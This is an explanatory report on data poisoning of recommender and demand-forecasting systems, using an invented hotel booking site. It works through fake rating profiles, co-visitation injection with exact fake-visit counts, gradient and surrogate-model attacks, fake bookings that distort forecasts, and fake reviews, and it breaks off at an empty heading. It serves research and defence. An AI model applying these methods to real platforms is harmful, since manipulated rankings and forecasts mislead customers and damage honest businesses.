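# Data poisoning of recommender and demand-forecasting models that retrain on customer behaviour

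## How do these models learn from customers, and where can false data enter?

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Recommenders, the models that choose which products, films or hotels a customer sees first, are vulnerable because they train on what customers do, and almost anyone can become a customer. Many demand-forecasting models are vulnerable too, because companies fit them to recent sales and bookings. Research goes back about twenty years, and the older papers call data poisoning of recommenders "shilling", after the accomplice who pretends to be an eager buyer.

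This report uses an invented hotel booking site as its running example, based on what large platforms publish about their own ranking. The site has two models. One ranks hotels for each visitor, and the other forecasts how many rooms guests will want each night, which hotels use to set prices and staffing. Booking.com's *How we work* describes its search results as the recommendation system its customers use most, and describes another system that suggests properties based on the bookings of guests with similar searches. An earlier version says a hotel must do well on click-through rate, gross bookings, and net bookings after cancellations to appear high on the page. Among the factors in their rankings, Airbnb lists a visitor's browsing history and past bookings, along with other users' searches and bookings, and Expedia lists review scores, the number of reviews, and the number of past bookings.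 All of this data comes from interactions, which are recorded actions by customers, and someone posing as a customer can add to it.

### The ranking model

An example table has one row for each of four users and one column for each of four hotels. Fourteen cells hold ratings from 1 to 5, and two are empty.

| | Harbour | Station | Garden | Abbey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
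| Chloe | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Dev | 1 | 1 | 5 | – |

The recommender predicts values for the empty cells and shows each user the hotels with the highest predictions. Collaborative filtering makes these predictions from the table alone, without descriptions of the hotels, by finding patterns that many users share.

One way to predict Ana's rating of the Station is to compare rows. Ana's and Ben's ratings of the three hotels they have both rated rise and fall together exactly, a correlation of +1, while Ana's and Chloe's move in opposite directions. Ben liked the Station, so Ana probably will too. *Hotel Recommendation System* (2019) describes an earlier hotel recommender that worked this way, using Pearson correlation to measure similarity. Another way is to compare columns. Everyone who rated both the Harbour and the Station gave them the same score, so the model treats the hotels as similar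 and predicts that Ana will give the Station a 5, as she did the Harbour. A site without ratings can measure the similarity of two hotels by co-visitation, meaning how often the same visitor views both.

Instead of making these comparisons, matrix factorisation gives each user and each hotel a short list of numbers, called latent factors, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists together. One factor is enough for the table above. If Ana has 2, Ben 1, Chloe −1 and Dev −2, while the Harbour and the Station have 1 and the Garden and the Abbey have −1, then adding 3 to the product of the user's and hotel's numbers gives every known rating correctly and predicts 5 for both empty cells. A person might interpret the factor as a taste for busy places over quiet ones, but the method only finds numbers that fit the ratings and doesn't label them. Real systems use many more factors and fit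 the ratings only approximately.

"Fit" has a definite meaning. As Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Recommender Systems*, set it out, training commonly looks for the parameters that minimise a sum of squared errors,

$$\sum_{(u,i)} w_{ui}\,(r_{ui}-\hat r_{ui})^2,$$

where $r_{ui}$ is user $u$'s rating of hotel $i$, $\hat r_{ui}$ is the prediction, and $w_{ui}$ is a weight. The sum runs over every filled cell. If an attacker adds a fifth row, its ratings count as much as Ben's unless the operator has found a reason to weight them down. And because every user's prediction draws on the same hotel factors, the extra row can change what Ana sees although she has never had anything to do with the attacker.

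Ratings are scarce, so booking sites rely heavily on clicks and bookings. In the hotel search data behind *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023), visitors clicked on 3.7% of the 34,702 hotel options displayed and booked 0.26%, about fourteen clicks per booking. A fake booking is therefore diluted by far fewer genuine ones than a fake click is. Bookings are also better evidence of preference, but faking one costs more.

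### The demand forecast

The second model can be very simple. Exponential smoothing, one of the most widely used forecasting methods, corrects the last forecast by a fraction of its error:

$$F(t) = F(t-1) + a\,\bigl(D(t) - F(t-1)\bigr).$$

Here $D(t)$ is the demand on day $t$, $F(t-1)$ is the forecast for day $t$ made the day before, and $F(t)$ is the forecast for the next day. The term in brackets is the residual, which is observed demand minus forecast demand. In an example from Gerbing (2024), *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting*, $a = 0.3$, the forecast was 128 and the actual figure was 133, so the next forecast is 128 + 0.3 × 5 = 129.5. In practice $a$ usually lies between 0.1 and 0.3, because much of each day's residual is noise and a model that adjusted fully to it would forecast worse.

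The formula is a weighted average of past observations, in which the observation from $j$ days before the latest one has weight $a(1-a)^j$ (Weisstein, *Exponential Smoothing*). With $a = 0.3$, the latest day has 30% of the weight, the day before it has 21%, and the day ten days before the latest has less than 1%. The effect of one day of false demand therefore fades on its own, and an attacker who wants a lasting shift has to keep supplying false demand. But the formula counts a booking made to move the forecast the same way as a real guest's booking.

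Simple smoothing gives the same forecast for every future night, so it doesn't suit a hotel whose demand varies by season. Holt's method adds a trend, and Holt-Winters also adds seasons. Unlike most shops, hotels can also use the bookings that guests have already made. The pickup method projects the final total from these. In an example from *Lead Times in Flux* (2025), an analysis of Airbnb lead times, guests had made 69% of their 2019 bookings by 17 days before the trip date. Dividing the bookings held at the same point before the 2020 date by 0.69 gave a forecast about 150 short of the actual 1,200, because people booked later in 2020.

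The multiplicative version of this method divides current bookings by the share of final bookings usually received by that point. When that share is 69%, each booking adds about 1.45 to the forecast. When it is 10%, each booking adds ten. Under this version, early bookings, genuine or not, therefore have the most influence on the projected total.

Aastveit, Lenkoski and Thorarinsdottir (2026), in *Dynamic factor and double PCA models for partially observed survival curves*, apply the same intuition in a more careful model of short-term rentals in 500 markets. They track the share of rooms taken for each stay date as the date approaches, and assume that a market that fills unusually fast at first will probably continue to do so. This assumption is often right. For example, occupancy for one night of a San Francisco music festival in 2022 departed from its usual path 200 days beforehand and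 finished far above it. Pricing algorithms use these forecasts, so forecasting errors soon lead to wrong prices.

Other inputs indicate demand further ahead or correct the booking count for no-shows. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, mentions balancing overbookings against no-shows as one use of room demand forecasts, which requires an estimate of how many bookings will go unused. Pan, Wu and Song, in *Forecasting hotel room demand using search engine data*, tested search volumes for five related queries as predictors of room demand in a tourist city. Yang, Pan and Song found that using traffic to a destination's tourism website significantly reduced errors in short-run forecasts of room nights sold. Vendors now sell such data. According to Hospitality Today's *Forward-looking data for hotel forecasting*, one product pools searches from travel sites and flight queries, and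 another pools advance bookings from over 35,000 hotels. A hotel that buys these feeds depends on searches and bookings that it never recorded and cannot inspect.

### What happens to yesterday's data

Whether a false interaction has any effect depends on what the operator does with new data.

Under periodic retraining, the operator stores customer interactions until the next run, then refits the model on either the whole history or only the most recent days. *Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016) describes this arrangement for security classifiers, where a fixed interval or a fall in accuracy triggers the run. It points out that this opens an attack surface, because the stored data comes from an environment the operator does not control. The delay does give the operator time to inspect the data before retraining.

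Fully refitting a large recommender takes a lot of computation. Incremental updating instead adjusts the existing model using only the new interactions, so yesterday's data changes the parameters soon after it arrives, and the operator may then discard that data. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SA-CAISR* that a model tuned only on fresh data tends to lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is replay, in which the operator stores some past interactions and mixes them into each update. The live recommender in the *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) takes its update data from the last 14 days of clicks and purchases. A given number of fake clicks makes up a much larger share of 14 days of data than of a year's data.

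*Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre, 2025) uses "stability" for a retrained model's ability to retain old patterns and "plasticity" for its ability to adapt to new ones. Poisoned data adds a new pattern like any other, so a more plastic model should learn it faster and also lose it faster once the attacker stops, while a more stable model should be slower to do both.

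A fixed model keeps the same parameters, which reduces accuracy less than many forecasters assume. *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) compared ten models on two sets of retail sales data, with retraining intervals of up to a year. The baseline for the daily data was weekly retraining, which is common in practice. With no retraining at all, the error of the point forecasts grew by less than 5% for nearly every model. On the daily data, however, forecasts of the range of likely outcomes got worse as the intervals lengthened. Demand in both datasets was also stable, so the result may not hold where demand changes suddenly, as it can for a hotel in a pandemic.

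A model with fixed parameters can still take in new customer data, including false data. Exponential smoothing with a constant $a$ takes in yesterday's demand every morning, and a ranking formula that nobody has retrained for months can still use this week's click-through rate. Stopping retraining therefore keeps new false data out of the model's parameters but not out of its inputs. The discussion of continual retraining covers the feedback loop, in which a poisoned model's output shapes its next round of data.

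### The entry points and their price

The costs below are degrees of effort, not market prices.

| Entry point | What it costs to fake | Model that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Review | An account and plausible text; also a paid stay, where the site accepts reviews only from guests | Ranking |
| Rating | An account, or a small fee to someone who has one | Ranking |
| Click | A few seconds of activity, no money | Ranking |
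| Search | About the same as a click | Ranking; forecast, if it uses search volume |
| Abandoned basket | A few steps more than a click, still no payment | Ranking, if the site counts it as interest; forecast, if it uses site traffic |
| Booking later cancelled | A means of payment, and perhaps money tied up until the refund | Both, at least until the cancellation |

People already pay for some of this false data. A prime example of poisoning, according to Nguyen and colleagues, is recruiting a crowd of users to post fraudulent ratings for a small fee each. They say fake reviews that get particular films recommended more often are another well-documented case.

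A booking with free cancellation, shown in the last row, looks like the strongest evidence a customer can give, but it may end up costing the customer nothing. Its effect depends on how bookings are counted. In Booking.com's three ranking figures, a booking that is later cancelled raises gross bookings but is excluded from net bookings. In a pickup forecast, it counts in full until the guest cancels, and by then the hotel may have repriced the night. Some operators count only bookings that aren't cancelled. *Recommending Search Filters To Improve Conversions At Airbnb* (2026), for example, evaluates its experiments this way. A later cancellation removes the false success from such a count, but it doesn't undo the booking's effect on decisions made in the meantime.

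False data can also come from outside the site. For properties that are new or have few reviews, Expedia may use review scores from other widely used travel sites without verifying them. These properties also have the least genuine data to dilute a fake score.

### The attacker

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can afford. Any claim that an attack "works" is empty without one.

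Attackers usually want to promote or demote a target item. On the booking site, a hotel owner wants more visitors to see his hotel, or fewer to see the one across the street. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) adds a third goal, system degradation, which makes recommendations worse in general and would mostly interest a rival platform. An attacker targeting the forecast wants to push predicted demand for some dates up or down.

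A white-box attacker has the model, its parameters and the full interaction history, a black-box attacker has none of these, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues consider grey-box attacks especially important for recommenders. Outsiders can read a booking site's reviews and prices, for example, but cannot see its click logs. An attacker who cannot see the real model may train a surrogate and use it to plan the attack.

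The planning problem has a standard form, which Wang and colleagues write as one optimisation inside another. With genuine data $D$ and malicious data $D_M$,

$$\max_{D_M}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(D, D_M, \theta^*) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(\theta;\, D, D_M).$$

The inner line describes the operator's ordinary training run, which produces the parameters $\theta^*$. The outer line describes the attacker's choice of data, scored by how well the trained model serves his goal. He can't change the parameters directly, so he has to predict how the operator's training will respond to the data he adds, and those predictions will be inaccurate if his surrogate model is poor.

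An attacker's budget is the number of fake profiles (accounts the attacker controls, with all their interactions) he can run and the number of interactions each can have before it stands out. Nguyen and colleagues argue that enough fake users could manipulate any recommender, but that attackers are limited in practice because large numbers of fake users leave traces that an operator can use to find them.

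Two measures connect budget to result. The injection ratio is the number of fake profiles divided by the number of genuine users, so 500 fakes on a site with 100,000 genuine users make 0.5%. Papers sometimes divide by something else, such as all interactions, and their percentages are then not comparable. The hit ratio, HR@K, is the share of genuine users whose top K recommendations contain the target item. If the target hotel was in the top ten for 200 of those 100,000 users before the attack and for 3,000 after it, HR@10 rose from 0.2% to 3%. The figure from before the attack is essential, since a popular hotel has a high hit ratio with no help from anyone. (Ordinary accuracy tests use the same name for something else, namely how often the list contains an item that the user went on to choose.)

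Two related attacks are easy to confuse with poisoning. Profile pollution tampers with a real user's history, for instance by planting page views in their browser to change their recommendations. It usually needs a security flaw in the website, which limits how many people it can reach. An adversarial attack manipulates the input to a trained model without changing the model's parameters, for instance by altering a hotel's listing so that a ranking model scores it too highly. Poisoning changes the parameters, so its effect reaches many users and lasts until later training undoes it.

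On a live site the boundary is less clear. A burst of fake clicks can raise a hotel's click-through rate the same day, without any retraining, and those clicks are still in the log when the next training run begins.

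## How do fake profiles change what a recommender shows?

Suppose a fifth hotel, the Mill, joins the booking site. No guest has rated it yet, and its owner wants the site to recommend it. He could create a fake profile that gives the Mill 5 out of 5. The profile also needs to rate some other hotels, because otherwise the recommender couldn't tell which genuine guests it resembles. These other hotels are called filler items, and they largely determine whose recommendations change.

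### Profiles written by hand

The earliest attacks used simple rules to choose and rate fillers. *Shilling recommender systems for fun and profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) used two types of profile. A random profile gives the target the top rating and gives random ratings to randomly chosen fillers. An average profile does the same but gives each filler its average rating from genuine users. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues later added the segment profile, which gives top ratings to hotels that one group of guests likes and bottom ratings to the rest of its fillers. To demote the target, an attacker gives it the lowest rating instead of the highest.

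The table below shows one profile of each kind and its correlation with each of the four guests from the previous section. Each correlation uses only the hotels that both the profile and the guest have rated.

| Profile | Harbour | Station | Garden | Abbey | Mill | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | −0.19 | +0.32 | −0.32 | +0.19 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | +0.50 | 0 | 0 | +0.50 |
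| Segment | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The random profile doesn't resemble anyone much. The average profile resembles the guests more closely, and it is as close to Ana as to Dev, whose tastes are opposite, because its bland ratings partly agree with both. The segment profile matches Ana and Ben perfectly. When the recommender searches for someone who is like Ana and has rated the Mill, it finds only this profile, so it predicts that she will like the Mill too. A recommender that also uses negative correlations would predict that Chloe and Dev will dislike the Mill, so the owner would attract half the guests at the expense of the rest.

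Segment profiles also work on recommenders that compare columns instead of rows, the type Mobasher and colleagues designed them for. Each profile gives the Mill the same rating as the Harbour and the Station, so the recommender treats the three hotels as similar and suggests the Mill to anyone who liked the Harbour.

The main difficulty for an attacker, which a table of four hotels doesn't show, is making fake profiles overlap with real guests' ratings. On a site with 10,000 hotels, a fake profile with 30 random fillers shares on average 0.03 hotels with a guest who has rated ten, so for nearly all guests the recommender has no shared ratings to correlate. But if 5% of guests have rated one famous hotel, adding that hotel gives the profile a rating in common with all of them, and with a few such hotels the recommender can start computing correlations. Profiles that use popular items as fillers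 are called bandwagon profiles. Burke and colleagues proposed popular fillers in 2005 to give each fake profile more neighbours, according to *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020). For a bandwagon profile, the attacker only has to know which hotels are famous, whereas an average profile requires every filler's average rating, though booking sites display both.

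On a site that records clicks rather than ratings, the attacker chooses only which hotels to click. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used for comparison a version of the bandwagon attack that drew a tenth of each profile's items from the most popular ones and the rest at random.

Fillers matter in matrix factorisation too. The example in the previous section gave each guest a number (Ana 2, Ben 1, Chloe −1, Dev −2) and each hotel a number (1 for the Harbour and the Station, −1 for the Garden and the Abbey), and predicted ratings by adding 3 to their product. If a fake profile rates only the Mill, at 5, the model can fit that rating equally well by giving the profile 2 and the Mill 1, so that the Mill suits Ana, or by giving them −2 and −1, so that it suits Dev. The segment profile's fillers fit only if the profile's number is 2, so the Mill's number must be 1,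 and the model predicts that Ana will give the Mill a 5, Ben a 4, Chloe a 2 and Dev a 1. Real models have many more factors, but the fillers still place the fake profile near some genuine guests, and its rating of the target still pulls the target towards them.

Profiles that follow one recipe tend to resemble each other, and Tang and colleagues point out that they can form clusters an operator can find. The recipes are also not based on how the platform's model trains, so there is no reason to think they produce the most damaging profiles an attacker could write.

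### Co-visitation

Lists headed "people who viewed this also viewed" use co-visitation instead of ratings. The site corrects the number of co-visits for how popular each item is, since otherwise the most viewed hotels would appear on every list. Yang and Gong, in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, a conference paper from 2017, take two versions of this calculation from publications by Amazon and Google. Amazon's is

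$$s(i,j)=\frac{w(i,j)}{\sqrt{w(i)\,w(j)}},$$

where $w(i,j)$ is the number of co-visits and $w(i)$ and $w(j)$ are the two items' total views. YouTube's had the plain product $w(i)\,w(j)$ underneath, without the square root.

Suppose the Mill's owner wants his hotel to appear on the page of a well-known hotel, which Yang and Gong would call the anchor. The anchor has 2,500 views. The last hotel on its list, a rival, has 1,600 views and shares 100 co-visits with the anchor, so their similarity is 100 / √(2,500 × 1,600) = 0.05. The Mill has 100 views and no co-visits with the anchor. Each fake co-visit adds one co-visit between the Mill and the anchor and one view to each. After 28 of them, the Mill is still slightly behind the rival. The 29th puts the Mill in the rival's place by raising its similarity to the anchor to 29 / √(2,529 × 129) ≈ 0.0508. The rival's similarity has fallen to 0.0497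 because the fake co-visits added views to the anchor.

The 29 fake visits outweigh 100 genuine ones because the formula divides the rival's co-visits by the square root of 1,600 and the Mill's by only the square root of 129. How much this helps the target depends on how obscure it is, as the same calculation shows for other starting points.

| Views the target already has | Fake co-visits needed, square-root formula | Fake co-visits needed, product formula |
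|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 1 |
| 100 | 29 | 7 |
| 1,600 | 104 | 107 |
| 10,000 | 254 | 667 |

The correction makes sense when the viewers are real. If a hotel has had only 100 viewers and 29 of them also viewed the anchor, the two probably appeal to the same people. But the correction also means that the items with the least genuine data take the fewest fake visits to promote. According to Yang and Gong, YouTube left out items whose views fell below a threshold. With a threshold of 500 views, the Mill would need 400 more before it could appear in any list. That is a real obstacle, but a smaller one than it looks, because the owner can spread the 400 visits over several anchors. With 500 views, the Mill needs 56 co-visits to beat a rival like this one, so 400 would be enough for seven such lists.

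The anchor's own popularity cancels out of the comparison, since it appears in both similarities. The number of fake co-visits needed to take a place on the list depends on the similarity of the hotel that currently holds it. Yang and Gong therefore treat the attack as an optimization problem, in which an attacker with a limited number of fake visits chooses the anchors that bring the most viewers in total without exceeding that limit. Demoting a hotel takes more fake visits than promoting one, because the attacker can't delete genuine co-visits and has to raise other hotels above the one he wants to hide. To push a hotel in third place off a list of five, he must raise the hotels in fourth, fifth and sixth place above it.

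All this assumes that the attacker knows the counts. Yang and Gong also simulated an attacker who sees only the recommendation lists, estimates each item's views from public signs such as the number of reviews, and corrects the estimates by watching how the lists change. This attacker gained almost a third as much exposure as one with full knowledge. Their trials on live websites are discussed with the evidence from real platforms.

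Obscurity doesn't help in every kind of recommender. When Tang and colleagues attacked models built on latent factors, unpopular targets reached far fewer users than popular ones did, even after the attack. They suggest that unpopular items start further away from genuine users in the space of factors. The comparison depends partly on what one measures, because relative to where they started, the least popular items gained more than the most popular ones. Still, a hotel owner who wants many people to see an unknown hotel has an easier job on a "people also viewed" list than in a personalised ranking. (A later attack called IndirectAD promotes an easier item first and links the target to it; the section on quantities returns to it.)

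### Searching for the best profile

An attacker who knows how the model trains can search for good fake profiles instead of following a recipe. The search is hard because he has to train a model to score each candidate set of profiles, which is the two-level structure described earlier. If he has ten profiles and chooses whether each one clicks on each of 100 hotels, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate sets.

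Gradient methods make this manageable. The attacker temporarily lets each fake click or rating take any value in a range, and works out how much his result would improve if that value rose slightly. He then moves all the values a little in the direction that helps, turns them back into valid clicks or ratings, retrains, and repeats. The hit ratio is no use as the measure of success here, since a small change in a hotel's score usually leaves every top-ten list as it was and so gives no sense of direction. Tang and colleagues use a smooth substitute,

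$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}=-\sum_{u}\log\frac{\exp(\hat r_{ut})}{\sum_i \exp(\hat r_{ui})},$$

where $\hat r_{ut}$ is the predicted score of target $t$ for genuine user $u$ and the lower sum covers all items. The loss falls whenever the target gains on the other items for anyone. Changing the loss changes the attack. To target one group, as a segment profile does, Xie and colleagues reward high scores for the target among that group's members and penalise them among everyone else.

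The difficult part is the gradient, because fake data affects the predictions only through training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, found a way to approximate it for matrix factorisation. They assumed a worst case, an attacker who knows the data, the algorithm and its settings. Their starting point is that a trained model satisfies certain equations, since at the minimum of the training loss no small change in the parameters can reduce it further. If the users' factors stay fixed, these equations give each hotel's factors directly:

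$$y_j=\Bigl(\lambda I+\sum_{u} x_u x_u^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1}\sum_{u} r_{uj}\,x_u .$$

Here $x_u$ holds the factors of user $u$, $y_j$ holds those of hotel $j$, and $r_{uj}$ is the rating. The sums run over everyone who has rated the hotel, genuine or fake, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the factors from growing too large. Raising one fake rating slightly changes $y_j$ in proportion to the matrix in front multiplied by the factors of the fake user who gave the rating.

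With one factor and $\lambda = 0$, each point on the fake rating changes the item's number by the fake user's number divided by the sum of the squares of all the raters' numbers. Suppose Ana has now stayed at the Mill and given it a 1. Measured from the midpoint of 3, that is −2, and Ana's number is 2, so the Mill's number is −1. The owner adds a fake profile whose number is also 2 and which gives the Mill a 5. The two ratings cancel, and the Mill's number rises to 0. Each point on the fake rating raises the Mill's number by 2 / (4 + 4) = 0.25, which changes Ben's predicted rating by 0.25 and Dev's by −0.5. If 100 genuine guests with the same mix of tastes as the original four had rated the Mill, each point would raise its number by only 2 / 254, or about 0.008. Fillers also matter to the attacker, because a fake profile whose factors are close to zero has almost no effect.

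This gradient is approximate because Li and colleagues treat genuine users' factors as unaffected by the fake data, although in a full training run the fake data changes them too. Once the Mill's number has changed, Ana's number changes to fit her rating of it, and that changes the numbers of the other hotels she has rated.

Li and colleagues optimised the fake ratings but picked the fillers at random, as the hand-made recipes did. Genuine users in their film-ratings data didn't choose films at random, so a statistical test on which films each profile had rated identified the fakes. They therefore built a second version that starts from the average and spread of each film's genuine ratings and is penalised for straying from them. Its profiles passed the test, but the attack was slightly weaker. Another variant rewards the attacker for raising the target while changing the site's other predictions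 as little as possible.

*Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and Liu, 2020) lets the optimisation choose the fillers too. The attack builds one fake profile at a time and adds each to the data before starting the next. A penalty on the size of the ratings pushes most of them towards zero, and the hotels left with the largest ratings become the fillers. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) applies the same general approach to recommenders that compare rows or columns, replacing the old recipes on the systems they were written for.

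Fang and colleagues also asked which genuine users are worth optimising for. Some users' data has much more effect than others' on how the model scores the target. The obvious way to measure this is to remove a user, retrain and compare, but on a large site that means thousands of training runs. An influence function estimates the answer from a single trained model. If the training data holds $n$ ratings, removing one of them changes a prediction $\hat r$ by approximately

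$$\Delta\hat r\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\hat r^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell .$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell$ measures how strongly that rating pushes the model's parameters to change. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss and measures how strongly the data as a whole resists that change. The gradient $\nabla\hat r$ measures how sensitive the prediction is to the parameters.

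A simple example shows that this works. Suppose a model predicts a hotel's rating as the average of its 100 ratings, which is 4. If a rating of 1 is removed, the formula gives a rise of (4 − 1) / 100 = 0.03, while averaging the other 99 ratings gives a rise of 0.0303. The approximation is rougher in a model with many factors, because removing data also changes $H$.

Fang and colleagues score each user by adding up the estimated effects of all that user's ratings on the predictions for the target item. They define a group's influence as the sum of its members' influences, so the most influential group consists of the highest-scoring users. The attack then tries to put the target on these users' lists and ignores everyone else, which made it stronger in their experiments. The influence function scores genuine users to decide where to aim, and the gradient method still generates the fake profiles.

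### What the earlier gradients left out

Tang and colleagues went back over this line of work and found a flaw. Write $\hat X$ for the fake data and $\theta^*$ for the trained parameters. By the chain rule, the gradient of the attack loss has two parts:

$$\nabla_{\hat X}\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}}{\partial \hat X}+\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}}{\partial \theta^*}\cdot\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \hat X}.$$

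The term before the plus sign is the direct effect of the fake data with the parameters held fixed, and the term after it is the effect through training. Tang et al. say that every earlier attack they examined, including those by Li et al. and Fang et al., ignored the effect through training. The omission is strange because poisoning works by changing the parameters.

The earlier attacks worked only because of the models they used. In the equation for $y_j$ above, the ratings appear explicitly, so the direct term includes at least the last step of training, in which the hotels' factors adjust to the data. Most current recommenders instead train by making many small corrections to their parameters, and their predictions depend only on those parameters. For these models the direct term is exactly zero, so an attacker who used only that term would learn nothing.

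Tang and colleagues compute the missing term by keeping a record of the model at every training step and working backwards through all of them. The memory and time this takes grow with the number of steps, which makes it impractical for large models. Going back through only the last few steps needs less of both. On a small artificial dataset, using 5 of 100 steps gave about 65% of the hit ratio that all 100 gave. With a different model, an approximate gradient led to a stronger attack than the full calculation did. Tang and colleagues suspect that a little noise helps the search escape from poor solutions.

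When an attack from before 2020 did little damage, a bad gradient may have been part of the reason, so the result is weak evidence that the recommender was robust.

### Attacking a model the attacker can't see

So far the attacker has known the model. The owner of the Mill doesn't know which model the booking site uses, so he trains a surrogate on whatever data he can collect, designs fake profiles that work against it, and hopes they also work against the real model. Researchers say an attack transfers if it does. Tang and colleagues criticize earlier experiments for testing each attack on the same model used to design it, which doesn't show whether the attack transfers.

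Their own experiment used check-ins from Gowalla, a location-sharing network, with about 13,100 users and 14,000 venues. For each surrogate, they generated 131 fake users, 1% of the genuine number, added them to the data, and trained several other recommenders from scratch on the result. Profiles from a matrix factorisation surrogate transferred well to all of these recommenders when generated with the corrected gradient, but did much worse in most cases when generated with only the direct term.

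Attacks worked better when the surrogate resembled the target recommender. A surrogate that was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, did particularly well against another autoencoder. One recommender measured the distance between users and items, whereas the surrogates multiplied factors together, but this difference had little effect on the attacks. A recommender that compares columns directly and has no latent factors was harder to attack from most surrogates, though the corrected matrix factorisation attack still worked on it. Random profiles gave inconsistent results.

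Xie and colleagues argue that attacks of this kind still fit their surrogate too closely. They ran Tang and colleagues' attack on MovieLens-1M, a standard set of film ratings. It raised the target items' hit ratio by 32% over the unattacked level when the victim was the surrogate itself, but only by 16% to 22% on three other models. When they replaced the surrogate, plain matrix factorisation, with a more sophisticated model that passes information along a graph of users and items, the profiles transferred less well to most of the other models. Xie and colleagues think the profiles had adapted to quirks of that graph.

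Their remedy, SharpAP, adds a third level to the problem:

$$\min_{\hat X}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(\theta^*+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(\theta;\,X,\hat X).$$

As before, training on the genuine data $X$ and the fake data $\hat X$ produces the surrogate's parameters $\theta^*$, and a lower attack loss is better for the attacker. The new step shifts these parameters by a small amount $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, in the direction that raises the attack loss most. The attacker then improves the fake profiles against the shifted model. Profiles that still work after the worst small shift should depend less on the surrogate's exact parameters. The new step requires one more gradient calculation per round and adds about 5% to the running time. A very small shift leaves the original attack almost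 unchanged, while a large one produces a model that no longer resembles a working recommender.

Xie and colleagues report that adding this step to Tang and colleagues' attack raises the hit ratio by 48% on one victim model and by 27% on matrix factorisation, but those figures compare SharpAP with no attack. Compared with the same attack without the step, the gains are about 30% and 5%. These figures support their argument better than the reported ones, because the step added little on matrix factorisation, which the attacker already had as the surrogate, and between 15% and 31% on the four models the attacker hadn't seen.

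Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. They prove that the shifted loss limits how badly the attack can do on the real model, but only if the real model's parameters lie within $\epsilon$ of the surrogate's. They argue that different recommenders end up with roughly similar parameters because they learn from the same interactions. But even two copies of the same model can end up far apart. In the one-factor example, reversing the sign of every guest's number and every hotel's number changes the parameters greatly but leaves all the predictions unchanged. This kind of closeness probably doesn't explain why SharpAP transfers better, so the case for the method rests on its experiments.

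Those experiments, like Tang and colleagues' transfer tests, generously assume that an attacker who doesn't know the model still has the genuine interactions it trains on. Both papers justify this by pointing out that many sites publish reviews, ratings or lists of followers, which an attacker can collect. This is plausible for a hotel site's reviews, but much less so for its clicks and bookings. A surrogate trained only on public reviews would differ from the real model in its data as well as its design, and the SharpAP results measure only the effect of a difference in design.

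## What do fake reviews and AI-simulated customers add?

The fake profiles in the previous section held only ratings or clicks, but most booking sites also let guests write reviews. A review can reach a model in three ways. Its star rating joins the table of ratings, with the effects already described. A program may convert its text into numbers, called features, for the recommender to use. A language model may also process the text directly, to rank hotels or to summarise what guests say about them. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recommenders in which a language model produces the recommendations from those in which it only helps a conventional model, for example by encoding text. It lists ByteDance, Kuaishou and Amazon among the companies that already use language models for recommendation.

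Review text has no direct effect on a model that uses only ratings. It may still persuade people to click or book, and the model then learns from those clicks and bookings.

### How a recommender reads reviews

DeepCoNN, a well-known research model, predicts ratings from review text using two neural networks. One processes all of a guest's reviews, and the other processes all of a hotel's reviews. Each network slides a set of filters along the text, and each filter responds to a certain kind of phrase, such as praise for a quiet room. The responses form a list of numbers that represents the guest or the hotel, much like the latent factors in matrix factorisation. The model predicts a rating from the two lists, and training adjusts the filters until the predictions fit the known ratings. Because a review holds more information than a rating, using review text helps most with guests and hotels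 that have little data.

False text can change a hotel's representation even when the ratings look ordinary. Suppose the Mill is a quiet hotel with 20 genuine reviews averaging 3.5 stars, and each review scores 0.1 for liveliness and 0.8 for quiet. Ana's reviews give her 0.9 for liveliness and 0.1 for quiet. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17, a poor match. The owner then posts two false four-star reviews about the bars and live music nearby, each scoring 0.9 for liveliness and 0 for quiet. These raise the average rating only from 3.5 to 3.55.

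The effect on the match depends on how the model combines reviews. If it averages their scores, the match rises only to 0.23. But networks of DeepCoNN's type usually keep only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the text. The Mill then scores 0.9 for liveliness, keeps its 0.8 for quiet, and matches Ana at 0.89. The 20 genuine reviews don't dilute the false ones, because adding low values to a list doesn't lower its maximum. A real network has many filters, and the attacker doesn't know what they respond to, so he can't be sure of an increase this large.

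A model that reads reviews can calculate the Mill's numbers from the text currently on the site, so a false review, like a burst of fake clicks, may change the ranking before any retraining.

### What generated reviews add to fake ratings

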